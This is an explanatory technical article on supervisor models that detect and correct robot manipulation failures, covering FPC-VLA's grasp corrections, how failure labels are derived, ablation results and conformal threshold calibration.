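# Supervisor models that predict and correct robot failures

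## What does a supervisor model do for a robot?

A supervisor model monitors the model that controls a robot, estimates whether the current attempt at a task will fail, and triggers a correction when failure looks likely. Most research on supervisors concerns robot arms that pick up, move and place objects. The model that controls the arm is called the base policy, and in recent work it is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLAs, gives their success rates as 80 to 90% on tasks they have trained on and 30 to 60% on new ones.

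*Spotter* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical failure. The robot is instructed to move a lime from a pan to a plate. At step 160 the gripper closes too far to the left and misses the lime. By step 192 the arm is heading for the plate with an empty gripper, following the path it would take if it were carrying the lime.

### Why the arm carries on

The training data explains much of this. Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person performs the task many times, and the policy learns to reproduce the movements that went with each image. Nearly all the recordings end in success. *FailSafe* (2025) states that robot datasets consist mainly of correct trajectories, which leave a robot unable to recover once something goes wrong. *RACER* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the same explanation.

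In recordings of successful attempts, an arm that has closed its gripper and risen from the table is always holding something. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as a possible explanation for failures after a missed grasp, that a policy can therefore learn to infer the stage of the task from the arm's pose. After a missed grasp, the pose resembles those recorded during transport, so the policy moves as if it were carrying the object. Other observations fit this explanation. When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed the target object from a simulated scene, the policy still performed the grasp where the object usually stood. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes a related problem in the winning entry to the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household tasks. Robots that had closed the gripper on empty air got stuck because the training data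 held almost no examples of opening it again. The team added a rule that fully opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where it was never closed in training. On selected tasks where missed grasps were common, the rule roughly doubled the success rate.

Base policies also act for short stretches without new images. A policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, and executes some or all of it before processing another image. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest of these stretches at half a second to a second. The usual justifications are that chunks limit the build-up of small errors, smooth the motion and cover the time the model needs to compute. The paper's experiments instead suggest that long chunks partly make up for missing history, since most policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames,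 while human demonstrators draw on memory. When policies received enough history as input, those that replanned most often did best.

Short memory also affects recovery, since one or two frames may not show that the arm has just missed a grasp. Chunking alone does not explain why the arm went on to the plate after missing the lime. The two policies that Li and colleagues tested on such tasks execute 16 and 25 steps per chunk, so the policy received at least one new set of images in the 32 steps after the miss.

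Four robot policies seldom recovered from failures unaided in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026), which tested them on a cheap real arm for 320 episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or time limit. The VLA π0.5 recovered from 8 of 26 failure events, and another VLA, Wall-X, from 8 of 39. ACT, an imitation learner without language pretraining, recovered from 2 of 31, and the small model SmolVLA from 1 of 31. The counts are small and the arm is imprecise.

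### From risk score to intervention

*SAFE* describes a basic loop that fits most supervisors. At time *t*, the base policy receives camera images, the instruction and the robot's state, and outputs a chunk of *H* movements. The robot executes the first *H′* movements, then the policy plans again. Meanwhile, the supervisor receives the record of the episode so far and outputs a risk score *s*ₜ. If *s*ₜ exceeds a threshold δₜ, the supervisor raises an alarm, which triggers an intervention. In *SAFE*, the robot stops or a person takes control. Other systems adjust the movement, retry the step, make a new plan or reset the scene.

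Very different models can produce the score. *SAFE* uses a network of one or two layers that takes the base policy's internal state as input. Li and colleagues use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text. The VLM rates each stretch of execution from 0 to 10, and a rating of 3 or higher raises a flag.

Some alarms don't need a learned model. Peng and colleagues' controller raises an alarm when the gripper has been commanded to hold but the force reading has dropped to near zero. This rule is fast and would have detected the failure with the lime. It would miss an arm firmly gripping the wrong fruit, because the force signal doesn't depend on the instruction. Errors like this are the main argument for a supervisor that takes in images and language.

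### Before, during and after an action

*Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), sorts monitoring systems by when they check an action and finds that the timing affects what a check can report.

Prediction in the strict sense means judging an action before it runs, when the supervisor can only accept it, reject it or rank it against alternatives. LEASH, one system in the survey, checks selected operations, such as opening the gripper, just before they happen. In 276 simulated runs per setting, with the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlling the robot, LEASH cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 11.23% to zero. Safe completions rose only from 78.99% to 80.80%. Blocking a bad action prevents damage, but the robot still needs a good action to replace it. Prediction also has a physical limit because, as Li and colleagues point out, it becomes clear whether a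 grasp holds only once the gripper has tried it.

In detection, the supervisor can compare the scene before and after an action to work out what went wrong. This method uses the best evidence, but by then the robot may already have dropped the object.

Checks made while the action runs combine detection and prediction, because they use what has happened so far to judge whether the robot will fail. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) defines failure detection as deciding, at each moment, whether the policy will fail if it continues for the time it has left. At step 192 of the lime episode, a supervisor can detect that the robot has missed the grasp, but the episode has not yet failed, so the supervisor can still predict that failure and perhaps prevent it. Papers tend to call both detection and prediction "failure detection", so it helps to check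 in each case how much of the action had already happened when the alarm came.

### Planning failures and execution failures

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning failures, in which the task is divided into steps incorrectly, from execution failures, in which the robot does not complete a step. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a planning failure in which a robot that has to put a cube in a drawer carries the cube over before opening the drawer. The task fails even if every movement is accurate. The missed lime is an execution failure, because reaching for the lime was the right step.

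The border is not always clear. "Wrong object" appears on both of Pacaud and colleagues' lists. A plan may name the green cup when the instruction asked for the red one, or the plan may be correct but the gripper still picks up the green cup. The lime episode also contains a second error, the decision to move on to transport with an empty gripper. Yu and Qiu call this "state mismatch" and class it as an error of understanding, separate from unstable grasps. They report it in 46% to 98% of failed trials, depending on the policy. These shares cannot be used to rank the causes of failure, because they overlap heavily with the other categories, even though the stated method allows only one main cause per trial.

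Checking for planning failures requires different evidence from checking for execution failures. Guardian, a VLM trained to detect failures, checks a plan using the instruction, the written plan and an image of the starting scene. It checks execution using images from before and after the step. A supervisor can therefore catch a planning failure before the arm moves, but only if there is a written plan to read. Many VLAs go straight from images and instruction to movement, so a wrong choice of step shows up only in the motion.

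### False alarms and misses

Every supervised episode falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the supervisor raised an alarm and whether the robot would have failed without one.

| Without an alarm, the episode would have... | Alarm raised | No alarm raised |
|---|---|---|
| failed | Correct alarm, if it came in time to help; otherwise a miss | Miss |
| succeeded | False alarm | Correct silence |

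Not all researchers require a warning to come early enough for the robot to act on it. Agia and colleagues count a detection as correct if the supervisor gives a warning at any point in a failed episode, and they report the time of the first warning separately. An alarm one second before the time limit therefore counts as a success. Because a robot could not use such a late warning, the detection rate means little without the detection time.

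A second difficulty is that once an intervention has changed the course of an episode, nobody can observe how the episode would have ended without the intervention. Researchers can let the base policy run to the end and only record the supervisor's alarms, or they can run the same scene twice, with and without the supervisor. Li and colleagues ran each scene twice, with the same instruction and step limit in both runs.

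An alarm also affects the result only through the intervention that follows. A correct alarm produces a rescue, a failure turned into a success, only if the intervention works. A false alarm produces a harm, a success turned into a failure, only if the intervention spoils what the policy was about to finish. Li and colleagues set their alarm threshold low because they consider a miss much worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable in their system, where the arm usually keeps moving while a second check reviews the alarm. A low threshold would be a poor choice for a robot that stops and calls a person at each alarm.

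### The simulated test suites

Four simulated test suites supply much of the evidence on supervisors.

- LIBERO has 40 tasks for a robot arm in four groups, which vary the spatial layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task.
- SIMPLER, also called SimplerEnv, recreates in simulation the scenes in which researchers recorded demonstrations on two real robots, a Google robot and the WidowX arm.
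- RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen. Its standard set has 24 tasks, of which 8 are pick-and-place and 16 involve operating something, such as a door, a drawer or a knob.
- ALFWorld presents household tasks as text. A language model issues commands such as opening a drawer and reads back the result, so the suite tests plans and leaves grasping out.

A supervisor has far more failures to correct on RoboCasa than on LIBERO. On LIBERO, Peng and colleagues list a 97.1% success rate for OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA running without a supervisor. The grasps at absent objects in *LIBERO-PRO* suggest that some of that success comes from memorised movements. On RoboCasa, the two policies that Li and colleagues tested reach success rates of 62.5% and 66.7% under the standard step limits.

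### Where supervisors came from

The idea is much older than learned policies. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must monitor whether its plan is succeeding. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX1, a program for a wheeled robot that pushed boxes. For each step, the program stored the facts that had to be true for the rest of the plan to work. Before every action, it checked these sets of facts from the end of the plan backwards and ran the step belonging to the first set that was true. In his example, the robot has to bring three boxes together. The program skips one push because two boxes are already touching, repeats a step by another route after the robot hits an unrecorded box, and calls for a new plan when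 it finds a door closed. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, developed monitoring and replanning further, but assumed that new information about the world arrives as logical statements. Cameras do not provide such statements, which created a role for learned models. In 2022 and 2023, language models took over the planning. As Li and colleagues recount, Inner Monologue fed success checks back to a language-model planner, and DoReMi used a VLM to check the planner's constraints during execution. From 2024, supervisors began monitoring learned policies directly. Dai and colleagues paired a VLM "supervisor" with a policy that followed its written corrections, and *FPC-VLA* (2025) gave a VLA a supervisor that predicts failures and corrects the movement.

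## How does a supervisor check and correct a grasp before it happens?

In the lime episode, a small shift to the right just before the gripper closed might have saved the attempt. *FPC-VLA*, by a team from Nankai University and Xiaomi, presents a supervisor that the system calls only when the gripper is about to open or close. The supervisor either approves the action or outputs the direction and size of a correction.

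There are good reasons to check when the gripper's state changes. *CycleVLA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that many failures occur between steps of a task, and it treats changes in the gripper's state as reliable markers of those transitions. *ActionGround* (Chandra, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault in all four VLAs it tested. The policies moved sideways at the moment of contact while the gripper was not yet over the object, so it closed too early or on nothing. Checking only at gripper changes also saves time, because FPC-VLA calls its supervisor at most three times in a task that takes hundreds of policy inferences.

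### One call, from prompt to numbers

The base policy has the same main parts as the VLA that Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) presented in *CogACT*. A VLM processes the camera image and the instruction, and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into movements in several passes, outputs the next 15 actions. Each action is a list of seven numbers:

*a* = [*x*, *y*, *z*, *r*ₓ, *r*ᵧ, *r*_z, *g*]

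The first three numbers shift the gripper and the next three rotate it, all relative to its current pose. The last number, *g*, is the gripper command, with 0 for close and 1 for open.

At every step the system compares the gripper command with the previous one. If the two differ by more than 0.5, it sends the current camera image and a prompt to the supervisor. The supervisor is Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an openly available VLM with seven billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

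The prompt gives the task and a question, then a list of permitted answers, then a few sample answers. In the paper's example, the task is to pick a chocolate bar from the bottom drawer and place it on the counter, and the question is whether the arm should close its gripper in the next step. An answer of "Yes" lets the action go ahead, while "No" comes with one or more directions, each marked large or small, as in the sample "No. Move down. Large. Rotate clockwise. Small."

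Turning that sample into numbers takes two lookups. In the sign table that the paper prints for the WidowX arm, down is negative *z* and clockwise is a negative rotation around the vertical axis. A small step is 0.01 and a large one 0.1. The correction is therefore

[0, 0, −0.1, 0, 0, −0.01, 0]

Suppose the policy had output [0.02, 0, −0.03, 0, 0, 0.05, 0], an invented action that moves the gripper slightly forward and down while closing it. Adding the correction gives

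[0.02, 0, −0.13, 0, 0, 0.04, 0]

If the units are metres and radians, the gripper now descends 13 cm instead of 3 cm, and its rotation changes by about half a degree.

The last number is still 0, so the gripper still closes, because the correction in the published equation always has a zero in the gripper position. Answering "No" to whether the gripper should close therefore changes only where it closes. The supervisor is not triggered again at the next step, because the current and previous commands are then both "close". The team's code may hold the gripper open until the arm has moved, but the paper does not describe such a step. Without it, the correction works only if the arm arrives before the fingers meet, which is plausible for a move of one centimetre but doubtful for ten.

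A supervisor can also cancel the command. Chandra and colleagues use a fixed rule that blocks the gripper from closing when it is 6 cm or more from the target horizontally. The rule works without a learned supervisor but requires the object's position, which the team took from the simulator's internal state. A robot in a kitchen would have to estimate it from images. The rule also allows any miss smaller than 6 cm. Together with similar rules for the other phases of the task, it raised the success rates of three VLAs by 2 to 6 percentage points and did not change that of a fourth, which already succeeded 92% of the time.

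### Corrections in words

A correction such as "move left, small" suits a language model because it consists of words, and a program can convert it into movement without further learning. According to *FPC-VLA*, the supervisor in RACER (Dai et al., 2024) instead gives corrected instructions that do not map directly onto changes in the action.

The same words can also apply to different robots. To test this, the FPC-VLA team trained a supervisor only on data from the Google robot and used it with the simulated WidowX arm. The paper calls the resulting success rates competitive and attributes them to the shared vocabulary, which separates judgements about the scene from the details of the arm.

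However, the vocabulary is coarse. It has two sizes and one rotation, around the vertical axis, so the supervisor cannot correct a tilted gripper. The example prompt lists up, down, left and right but not forward and backward, although both appear in the sign table. With that prompt, the supervisor cannot give the right correction when the gripper has stopped short of the object.

In *Phoenix* (2025), a language model again outputs a coarse motion instruction, but a second learned policy converts it into precise movements. The step size can then depend on the scene instead of being fixed, though this requires training another policy.

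### Making failure labels from successful demonstrations

Since robot datasets contain few failures, other teams produce examples of bad actions by disturbing a robot on purpose. The FPC-VLA team instead derives them from successful recordings, with no hand labelling, in five steps:

1. Find every time step *c* at which the gripper state changes by more than 0.5.
2. Keep the image from that step and from the three steps before it.
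3. For each kept step *t*, subtract its action from the action at the gripper change: Δ*a* = *a*_c − *a*ₜ.
4. Turn each difference into words. A difference of up to 0.01 gets no direction, one between 0.01 and 0.1 counts as small, and anything larger counts as large.
5. Combine the image, the task prompt and the resulting answer into one training example.

At step *c* the difference is zero, so the answer is "Yes". For the earlier images, the answer is "No" with the directions from step 4. The demonstrator had not yet closed the gripper in those images, so closing it there is treated as premature.

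The paper reports 100,000 synthetic entries per robot and 10,000 annotated ones. An earlier version lists 408,771 entries for the WidowX, 728,760 for the Google robot and 15,604 for the Franka, the arm used in LIBERO. That version also sets the WidowX thresholds ten times lower, at 0.001 and 0.01. Because the thresholds are also used as step sizes, the two versions describe corrections of very different sizes for the same arm.

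#### What the labels measure

The pipeline needs few resources and works with any dataset in the standard format. But the subtraction in step 3 may not give the distance to the right grasp. The WidowX examples come from the *BridgeData V2* dataset (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023), in which each action is a relative change in pose. *PoLAR* (2026) describes the same format, with a shift, a rotation and a gripper command at each step. Subtracting one of these actions from another gives a change in speed. To find how far the gripper still has to travel, the supervisor would need to add up the actions between *t* and *c*.

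Suppose an arm descends 2 cm per step for three steps, then stops and closes its gripper. At the first step it still has 6 cm to go, so the useful advice is "move down". But its action is −0.02 at that step and 0 when the gripper closes, and the thresholds turn the difference of +0.02 into "move up, small". Adding this correction to the current action slows the descent, which brings the arm's movement closer to the demonstrator's at the moment of closing, even though the gripper is still 6 cm too high.

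The paper calls the recorded action a pose in one place and a position increment in another, and it describes the quantity behind the words as a change in position. If the code subtracts recorded positions, the labels measure the remaining distance and the objection does not apply. The thresholds are weak evidence that the code does this. Walke and colleagues recorded at 5 steps per second, so if the units are metres, a difference of 0.1 between two increments would mean a change in speed of half a metre per second. That would make "large" a very rare label on the WidowX, whereas a remaining distance of 10 cm over three steps is somewhat easier to reach. The published equations alone do not show which reading is correct.

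On either reading, the "No" examples don't show real failures. Three steps at that rate cover 0.6 seconds, so a "No" example shows a gripper just before a successful grasp. The supervisor learns to recognise a grasp that comes slightly too early, but in the lime episode it has to recognise a gripper that has settled in the wrong place. It may still handle such cases, because demonstrators approach objects from many directions and the VLM has general knowledge from its original training, but the supervisor's training data doesn't teach them directly. The same applies to an arm about to grasp the wrong object, because in a successful demonstration the gripper nearly always approaches the right one.

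Some of the "Yes" labels may also be wrong, because the pipeline treats every gripper change as correct. BridgeData V2 contains 50,365 demonstrations by people and 9,731 recordings of a scripted policy that Walke and colleagues say "fails frequently". Unless the team excluded the scripted recordings, which the dataset allows, the training data includes some failed grasps labeled as good ones.

#### Accuracy on those labels

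The team compared the fine-tuned supervisor with four general-purpose VLMs, including the original Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on data from all three robots. The supervisor scored highest on each robot's data, but it had been trained on data from the same pipeline and the other models had not. The test therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the supervisor to reproduce the pipeline's labels, but it does not show that the supervisor can predict failed grasps.

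Overall accuracy can also make the model look better than it is. Up to three of the four images kept around each gripper change are labelled "No", so a model that always answered "No" could be right on up to three quarters of the yes-or-no judgements. The paper plots accuracy in a chart, but its text gives no separate rates for false alarms and misses.

### What the supervisor adds to task success

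The most direct evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time. It covers two simulated WidowX tasks, with 24 trials each, and two tasks on real two-armed robots, one on a Xiaomi robot and one on ALOHA. The paper's main experiments on the real robots used 50 trials per task. The table gives task success in percent.

| Setting | Spoon on towel (simulated) | Eggplant in basket (simulated) | Stack blocks (Xiaomi) | Move cup (ALOHA) | Mean |
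|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.2 | 75.0 | 84 | 90 | 82.1 |
| Supervisor gives no corrections | 70.8 | 70.8 | 74 | 86 | 75.4 |
| No supervisor | 70.8 | 70.8 | 72 | 84 | 74.4 |
| Full system, arm disturbed | 62.5 | 50.0 | 74 | 78 | 66.1 |
| No supervisor, arm disturbed | 54.2 | 25.0 | 60 | 64 | 50.8 |

Adding the supervisor raises mean success from 74.4% to 82.1%. Almost all of the gain depends on the corrections, since a supervisor that only approves or rejects reaches 75.4%. This would be expected from the published equation, because a "No" has no effect when there is no direction to add and the gripper command is left alone. An earlier version of the paper tested all four WidowX tasks and reported 64.6% success for the full system, compared with 58.3% both without a supervisor and with one that gave no corrections.

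Grasping success also rises, from 81.0% to 87.6% on the four tasks in the table, as one would expect from a supervisor that acts as the gripper closes.

The number of trials is small. In simulation, the system with the supervisor succeeded two more times with the spoon and one more time with the eggplant. Counting 50 trials for each real task, the full system succeeded in 124 of 148 attempts, and the system without a supervisor succeeded in 112. A standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.08, which means that if the supervisor made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in twelve.

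#### The disturbance test

The case for the supervisor is stronger when something pushes the arm off course. In a further test, the team randomly shifted the gripper's pose. Mean success fell from 74.4% to 50.8% without the supervisor, and from 82.1% to 66.1% with it, so the supervisor's advantage grew from about 8 percentage points to about 15. Under the same assumption about trial numbers, the robot succeeded 103 times with the supervisor and 81 times without it, in 148 attempts each. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

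The paper reports a 31.3% drop without a supervisor. This figure compares the undisturbed run of the full system (82.1%) with the disturbed run without a supervisor (50.8%), so it combines the effects of the disturbance and of removing the supervisor.

The strength of the disturbance is unclear. The current version of the paper gives a range of 0.01 to 0.1 and the earlier version gives 0.001 to 0.01, yet both report the same success rates for the two WidowX tasks.

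The test suits this supervisor well because a random shift leaves the policy's plan intact and moves the gripper slightly out of place, an error that a small push in one direction can correct. Success under such shifts is weak evidence that the supervisor can correct errors in which the robot misunderstands the scene or the instruction.

#### How much of the headline scores belongs to the supervisor

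FPC-VLA also has an action-fusion module that averages the current and earlier predictions for the present step, giving more weight to pose predictions that are recent and similar to the newest one. In the ablation, using only the newest prediction reduced mean success from 82.1% to 38.0%, a much larger drop than removing the supervisor caused.

The supervisor alone therefore does not explain the full system's scores against other VLAs. On the four WidowX tasks in SIMPLER, FPC-VLA scores 64.6% and CogACT, which has no supervisor, scores 51.8%. Removing the supervisor lowers FPC-VLA's score to 58.3%, which leaves about half of its lead. Fusion is not an obvious explanation for the remaining lead, because CogACT also averages past predictions by their similarity and uses windows of the same length as FPC-VLA's on the WidowX and Google robots. Differences in training may explain part of it.

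On the Google robot, FPC-VLA scores 78.0% and CogACT 74.8% in scenes matched to real photographs. In scenes with varied lighting, backgrounds and textures, FPC-VLA scores 65.8% and CogACT 61.3%. On five real tasks, FPC-VLA scores 86.0% and CogACT 78.4%. The paper doesn't report results without the supervisor for the Google robot or LIBERO, so it is unknown how much the supervisor contributes to those scores.

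Newer policies have beaten some of these results without a supervisor. On LIBERO, FPC-VLA averages 86.9% using a single camera, while Ma and colleagues list 96.9% for the VLA π0.5. Results in SIMPLER are mixed. *FrameSkip* (2026) lists π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, another recent VLA, at 57.1% each on WidowX tasks, below FPC-VLA's score. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) reach 71.9% in SIMPLER by changing how a VLA encodes its movements.

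FPC-VLA had too few trials for comparisons at this level. With 24 trials and a success rate near 79%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. *PoLAR* uses 240 trials for each of the same four tasks, which brings the standard error below 3 points.

### Time cost

FPC-VLA takes 0.176 seconds for an ordinary inference and 1.766 seconds, ten times as long, for one that includes the supervisor. The supervisor is called rarely, so it increases total inference time by much less. When the robot opens a drawer and places an apple inside, using the supervisor raises the total by 15%, from 35.2 to 40.5 seconds.

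The supervisor has to finish before the gripper moves, so the arm must wait about a second and a half just above the object. If nothing else on the table is moving, the wait only slows the grasp. But if the object is rolling or a person is handing it over, the scene may no longer match the image the supervisor assessed by the time the correction arrives. Calling the supervisor at every step would remove the risk of missing a step that needs correction, but the robot would spend most of its time waiting.

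### Failures between gripper changes

Calling the supervisor only when the gripper command changes saves computation, but the supervisor can miss failures between those changes. *FPC-VLA* acknowledges that the supervisor cannot respond when an object slips or drops after a successful grasp. Nor can it respond right after a grasp that failed from the start. If the supervisor had wrongly approved the grasp of the lime, its next call would have come over the plate, when the policy was about to open an empty gripper. Even a correct "No" would not have helped much then, because the supervisor can suggest small movements but cannot tell the robot to go back and grasp again.

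The paper suggests force sensors as a remedy. Peng and colleagues' force rule, for example, runs throughout transport and does not depend on a change in the gripper command. *CLAP* (2026), which concerns a robot with a suction cup, explains that images are a poor substitute because the cup and the surface hide each other just when the robot has to check the seal. CLAP measures the vacuum instead. If the sensor detects no held object for four steps in a row, about 0.13 seconds, the robot abandons the rest of its action chunk and plans again from a new image.

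Some tasks barely involve the gripper. Li, Jangir and colleagues analysed the movements associated with common verbs in the WidowX data and found that when the robot pushes an object or closes a drawer, the gripper typically closes late in the episode or never. FPC-VLA would rarely call its supervisor on such tasks, and perhaps only after the important part was over.

False alarms are harder to assess. A mistaken "No" moves a well-placed gripper away from the object. The training data may encourage this error, because as many as three quarters of the training images are labeled "No", while most of the grasps the robot attempts need no correction. In the ablation, it grasped the object in 81% of trials without any supervisor. The full system's higher success rate implies that the supervisor rescued more grasps than it spoiled on those four tasks, but it doesn't show how many of each there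 were. A supervisor with fewer false alarms might have raised the success rate further with the same corrections.

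## How is an alarm threshold set, and how is a supervisor scored?

FPC-VLA's supervisor outputs yes or no, so its users can't easily adjust how readily it raises an alarm. Most other supervisors output a risk score, and the people who deploy the robot choose the alarm threshold.

Suppose a supervisor monitors six episodes without intervening. Its highest risk scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in the three episodes that fail, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in the three that succeed. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three failures and causes no false alarms. A threshold of 0.25 catches all three failures but also raises an alarm in one successful episode. No threshold separates failures from successes completely, because one failure scored lower than one success. Moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms, so reducing both requires a risk score that better distinguishes failures from successes.

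The right balance between early warnings and false alarms depends on the job. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which presents a detector called FIPER, argues that earlier warnings may justify more false alarms in surgical assistance or on collaborative assembly lines. In logistics, a misplaced object is often harmless, while a person has to check every false alarm. FIPER combines its scores over a window of recent steps. Longer windows made it more accurate but usually delayed detection.

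### Counting correct and false alarms

The table shows the usual measures for a supervisor that catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. The last two columns differ only in the base policy's failure rate.

| Measure | Definition | 10% of episodes fail | 2% of episodes fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of failed episodes with an alarm | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of successful episodes with an alarm | 5% | 5% |
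| Precision | Share of episodes with an alarm that fail | 64% | 25% |
| Accuracy | Share of all episodes judged correctly | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the accuracy on failures and on successes | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The drop in precision follows from simple counting. If 100 of 1,000 episodes fail, the supervisor raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones (5% of 900), so 80 of 125 alarms are correct. If only 20 episodes fail, it raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so 16 of 65 are correct. In general, with failure rate *p*, recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F*,

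precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Alarms therefore become less trustworthy as the base policy improves, even if the supervisor stays the same. Test sets can hide this problem. For its real-robot experiments, *SAFE* collected 30 successful and 30 failed episodes per task. On a set with that balance, the supervisor in the table would have 94% precision.

If 2% of episodes fail, a supervisor that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 98%, which is higher than that of the supervisor in the table. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving it 50%, but does not show the drop in precision. Some papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which also depends on the failure rate *p*. A supervisor that raises an alarm in every episode has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), or 0.67 if half the episodes fail.

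AUROC is the probability that a random failed episode gets a higher score than a random successful one, so it does not require a threshold. In the six-episode example, the failure scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. It also equals the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but a robot runs at one threshold, and two supervisors with the same AUROC can have very different recall at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

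### Why false alarms must be counted per episode

A supervisor usually checks an episode many times, and a single alarm is enough to interrupt it. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a successful episode contains 20 independent checks. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A supervisor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check would then interrupt about 64% of successful episodes. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% per episode, the rate per check would have to be about 0.26%.

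Consecutive images look alike and tend to produce similar scores, so real checks are not independent. This usually makes the rate per episode lower than 64%, but researchers have to measure it on whole episodes because they can't calculate it from the rate per check alone. *SAFE* calculates AUROC from the highest score an episode has reached, since a single score above the threshold causes a false alarm in a successful episode.

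### Setting the threshold from successful episodes

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from held-out successful episodes so that the false-alarm rate per episode stays below a chosen level α. The functional version handles scores that change over time. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Run the base policy without interventions and collect successful episodes that played no part in training the supervisor. Divide them into a reference group and a calibration group.
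2. At each time step *t*, calculate the mean μₜ and the spread σₜ of the scores in the reference group. The spread can be the standard deviation.
3. For each calibration episode *i*, with scores *s*ᵢₜ, find the largest standardised excess over the whole episode: *D*ᵢ = maxₜ (*s*ᵢₜ − μₜ)/σₜ.
4. Sort the *n* values of *D* from smallest to largest and take the one at position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value *q*.
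5. Set the threshold at each time step to δₜ = μₜ + *q*σₜ.

With 99 calibration episodes and a level of 5%, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95. Suppose the 95th smallest excess is 2.4. If the reference episodes have a mean score of 0.20 and a spread of 0.05 at step 10, the threshold at that step is 0.20 + 2.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. If the mean is 0.30 and the spread is 0.10 at step 40, the threshold rises to 0.54. A score of 0.40 would raise an alarm at step 10 but not at step 40, where successful episodes often score that high.

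The method works because it reduces each episode to a single number, its largest excess. If a new successful episode resembles the 99 calibration episodes, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when they are all ranked by this number. Only the top five positions are above the 95th smallest calibration value, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. That chance applies to the whole episode, however many checks it includes and whether or not they are independent. The mean comes from a separate reference group because an episode that helped to set it would look more typical than a new one.

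#### Small calibration sets

At a level of 5%, the procedure needs at least 19 calibration episodes. With 19 or 20, position *k* is the last in the ranking, so the most unusual success sets the threshold. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) used 20 real calibration episodes per task at this level and reports that outliers sometimes made recall very low. On a task with blocks, one of its detectors had a precision of 100% but caught only 3% of the failures of the VLA π0.5. The score itself was useful, with an average precision of 0.73 over all thresholds, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve.

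Seligmann and colleagues also used a constant threshold throughout each episode, because their episodes varied too much in length for a threshold that changes with time. At a given step, the robot may still be reaching for a drawer in one episode and already closing it in another, so the mean score at that step describes neither episode well. Few successful episodes also last long enough to help set the threshold for the latest steps.

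### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits false alarms in successful episodes that resemble the calibration episodes. For these episodes, the 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration episodes, the actual rate for a given set is typically within about two percentage points of that average.

The guarantee does not limit misses. A supervisor that outputs random numbers can be calibrated to 5% false alarms, but it will catch only about 5% of failures. The level also does not give the probability that an alarm is correct. In the example where 2% of episodes fail, only a quarter of the alarms are correct at a level of 5%, although *SAFE* describes a score above the threshold as grounds to declare a failure "with nominal confidence" 1 − α, which would be 95%.

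Published results often use looser levels. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages its results over levels of 15%, 20% and 25%. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, a recall of 80% and a failure rate of 2%, about 7.5% of alarms would be correct. A stricter level raises precision but delays detection, because the score must climb higher to trigger an alarm.

The guarantee can also fail when conditions change. *SAFE* calibrated its thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones. In three of five benchmarks, the false-alarm rate rose above the chosen level.

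The 5% limit covers the first alarm in an episode but not the alarms that follow an intervention, because the calibration episodes show the base policy running without interventions. After the robot backs away from an object and tries again, it may be in a position, or at a stage of the task, that no calibration episode contains at that time step.

### Changed lighting, objects and wording

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested a SAFE-type supervisor under changed conditions and tried to make it more robust. They made slightly altered versions of familiar tasks, which they call contrast sets, then ran the base policy on them and recorded whether it succeeded. In simulation, they mainly added objects to the table and reworded instructions. On a real Franka arm, they also added clutter, changed the background and introduced new objects. SAFECAST adds the new episodes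 to both the training and calibration data.

The simulated tests used 2,406 episodes per policy from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with many kinds of perturbation. The real tests included new objects and tasks, clutter, changed lighting and different starting positions. The table gives F1, averaged over calibration levels from 10% to 90%.

| Base policy | Alarm in every episode | SAFE | SAFECAST |
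|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
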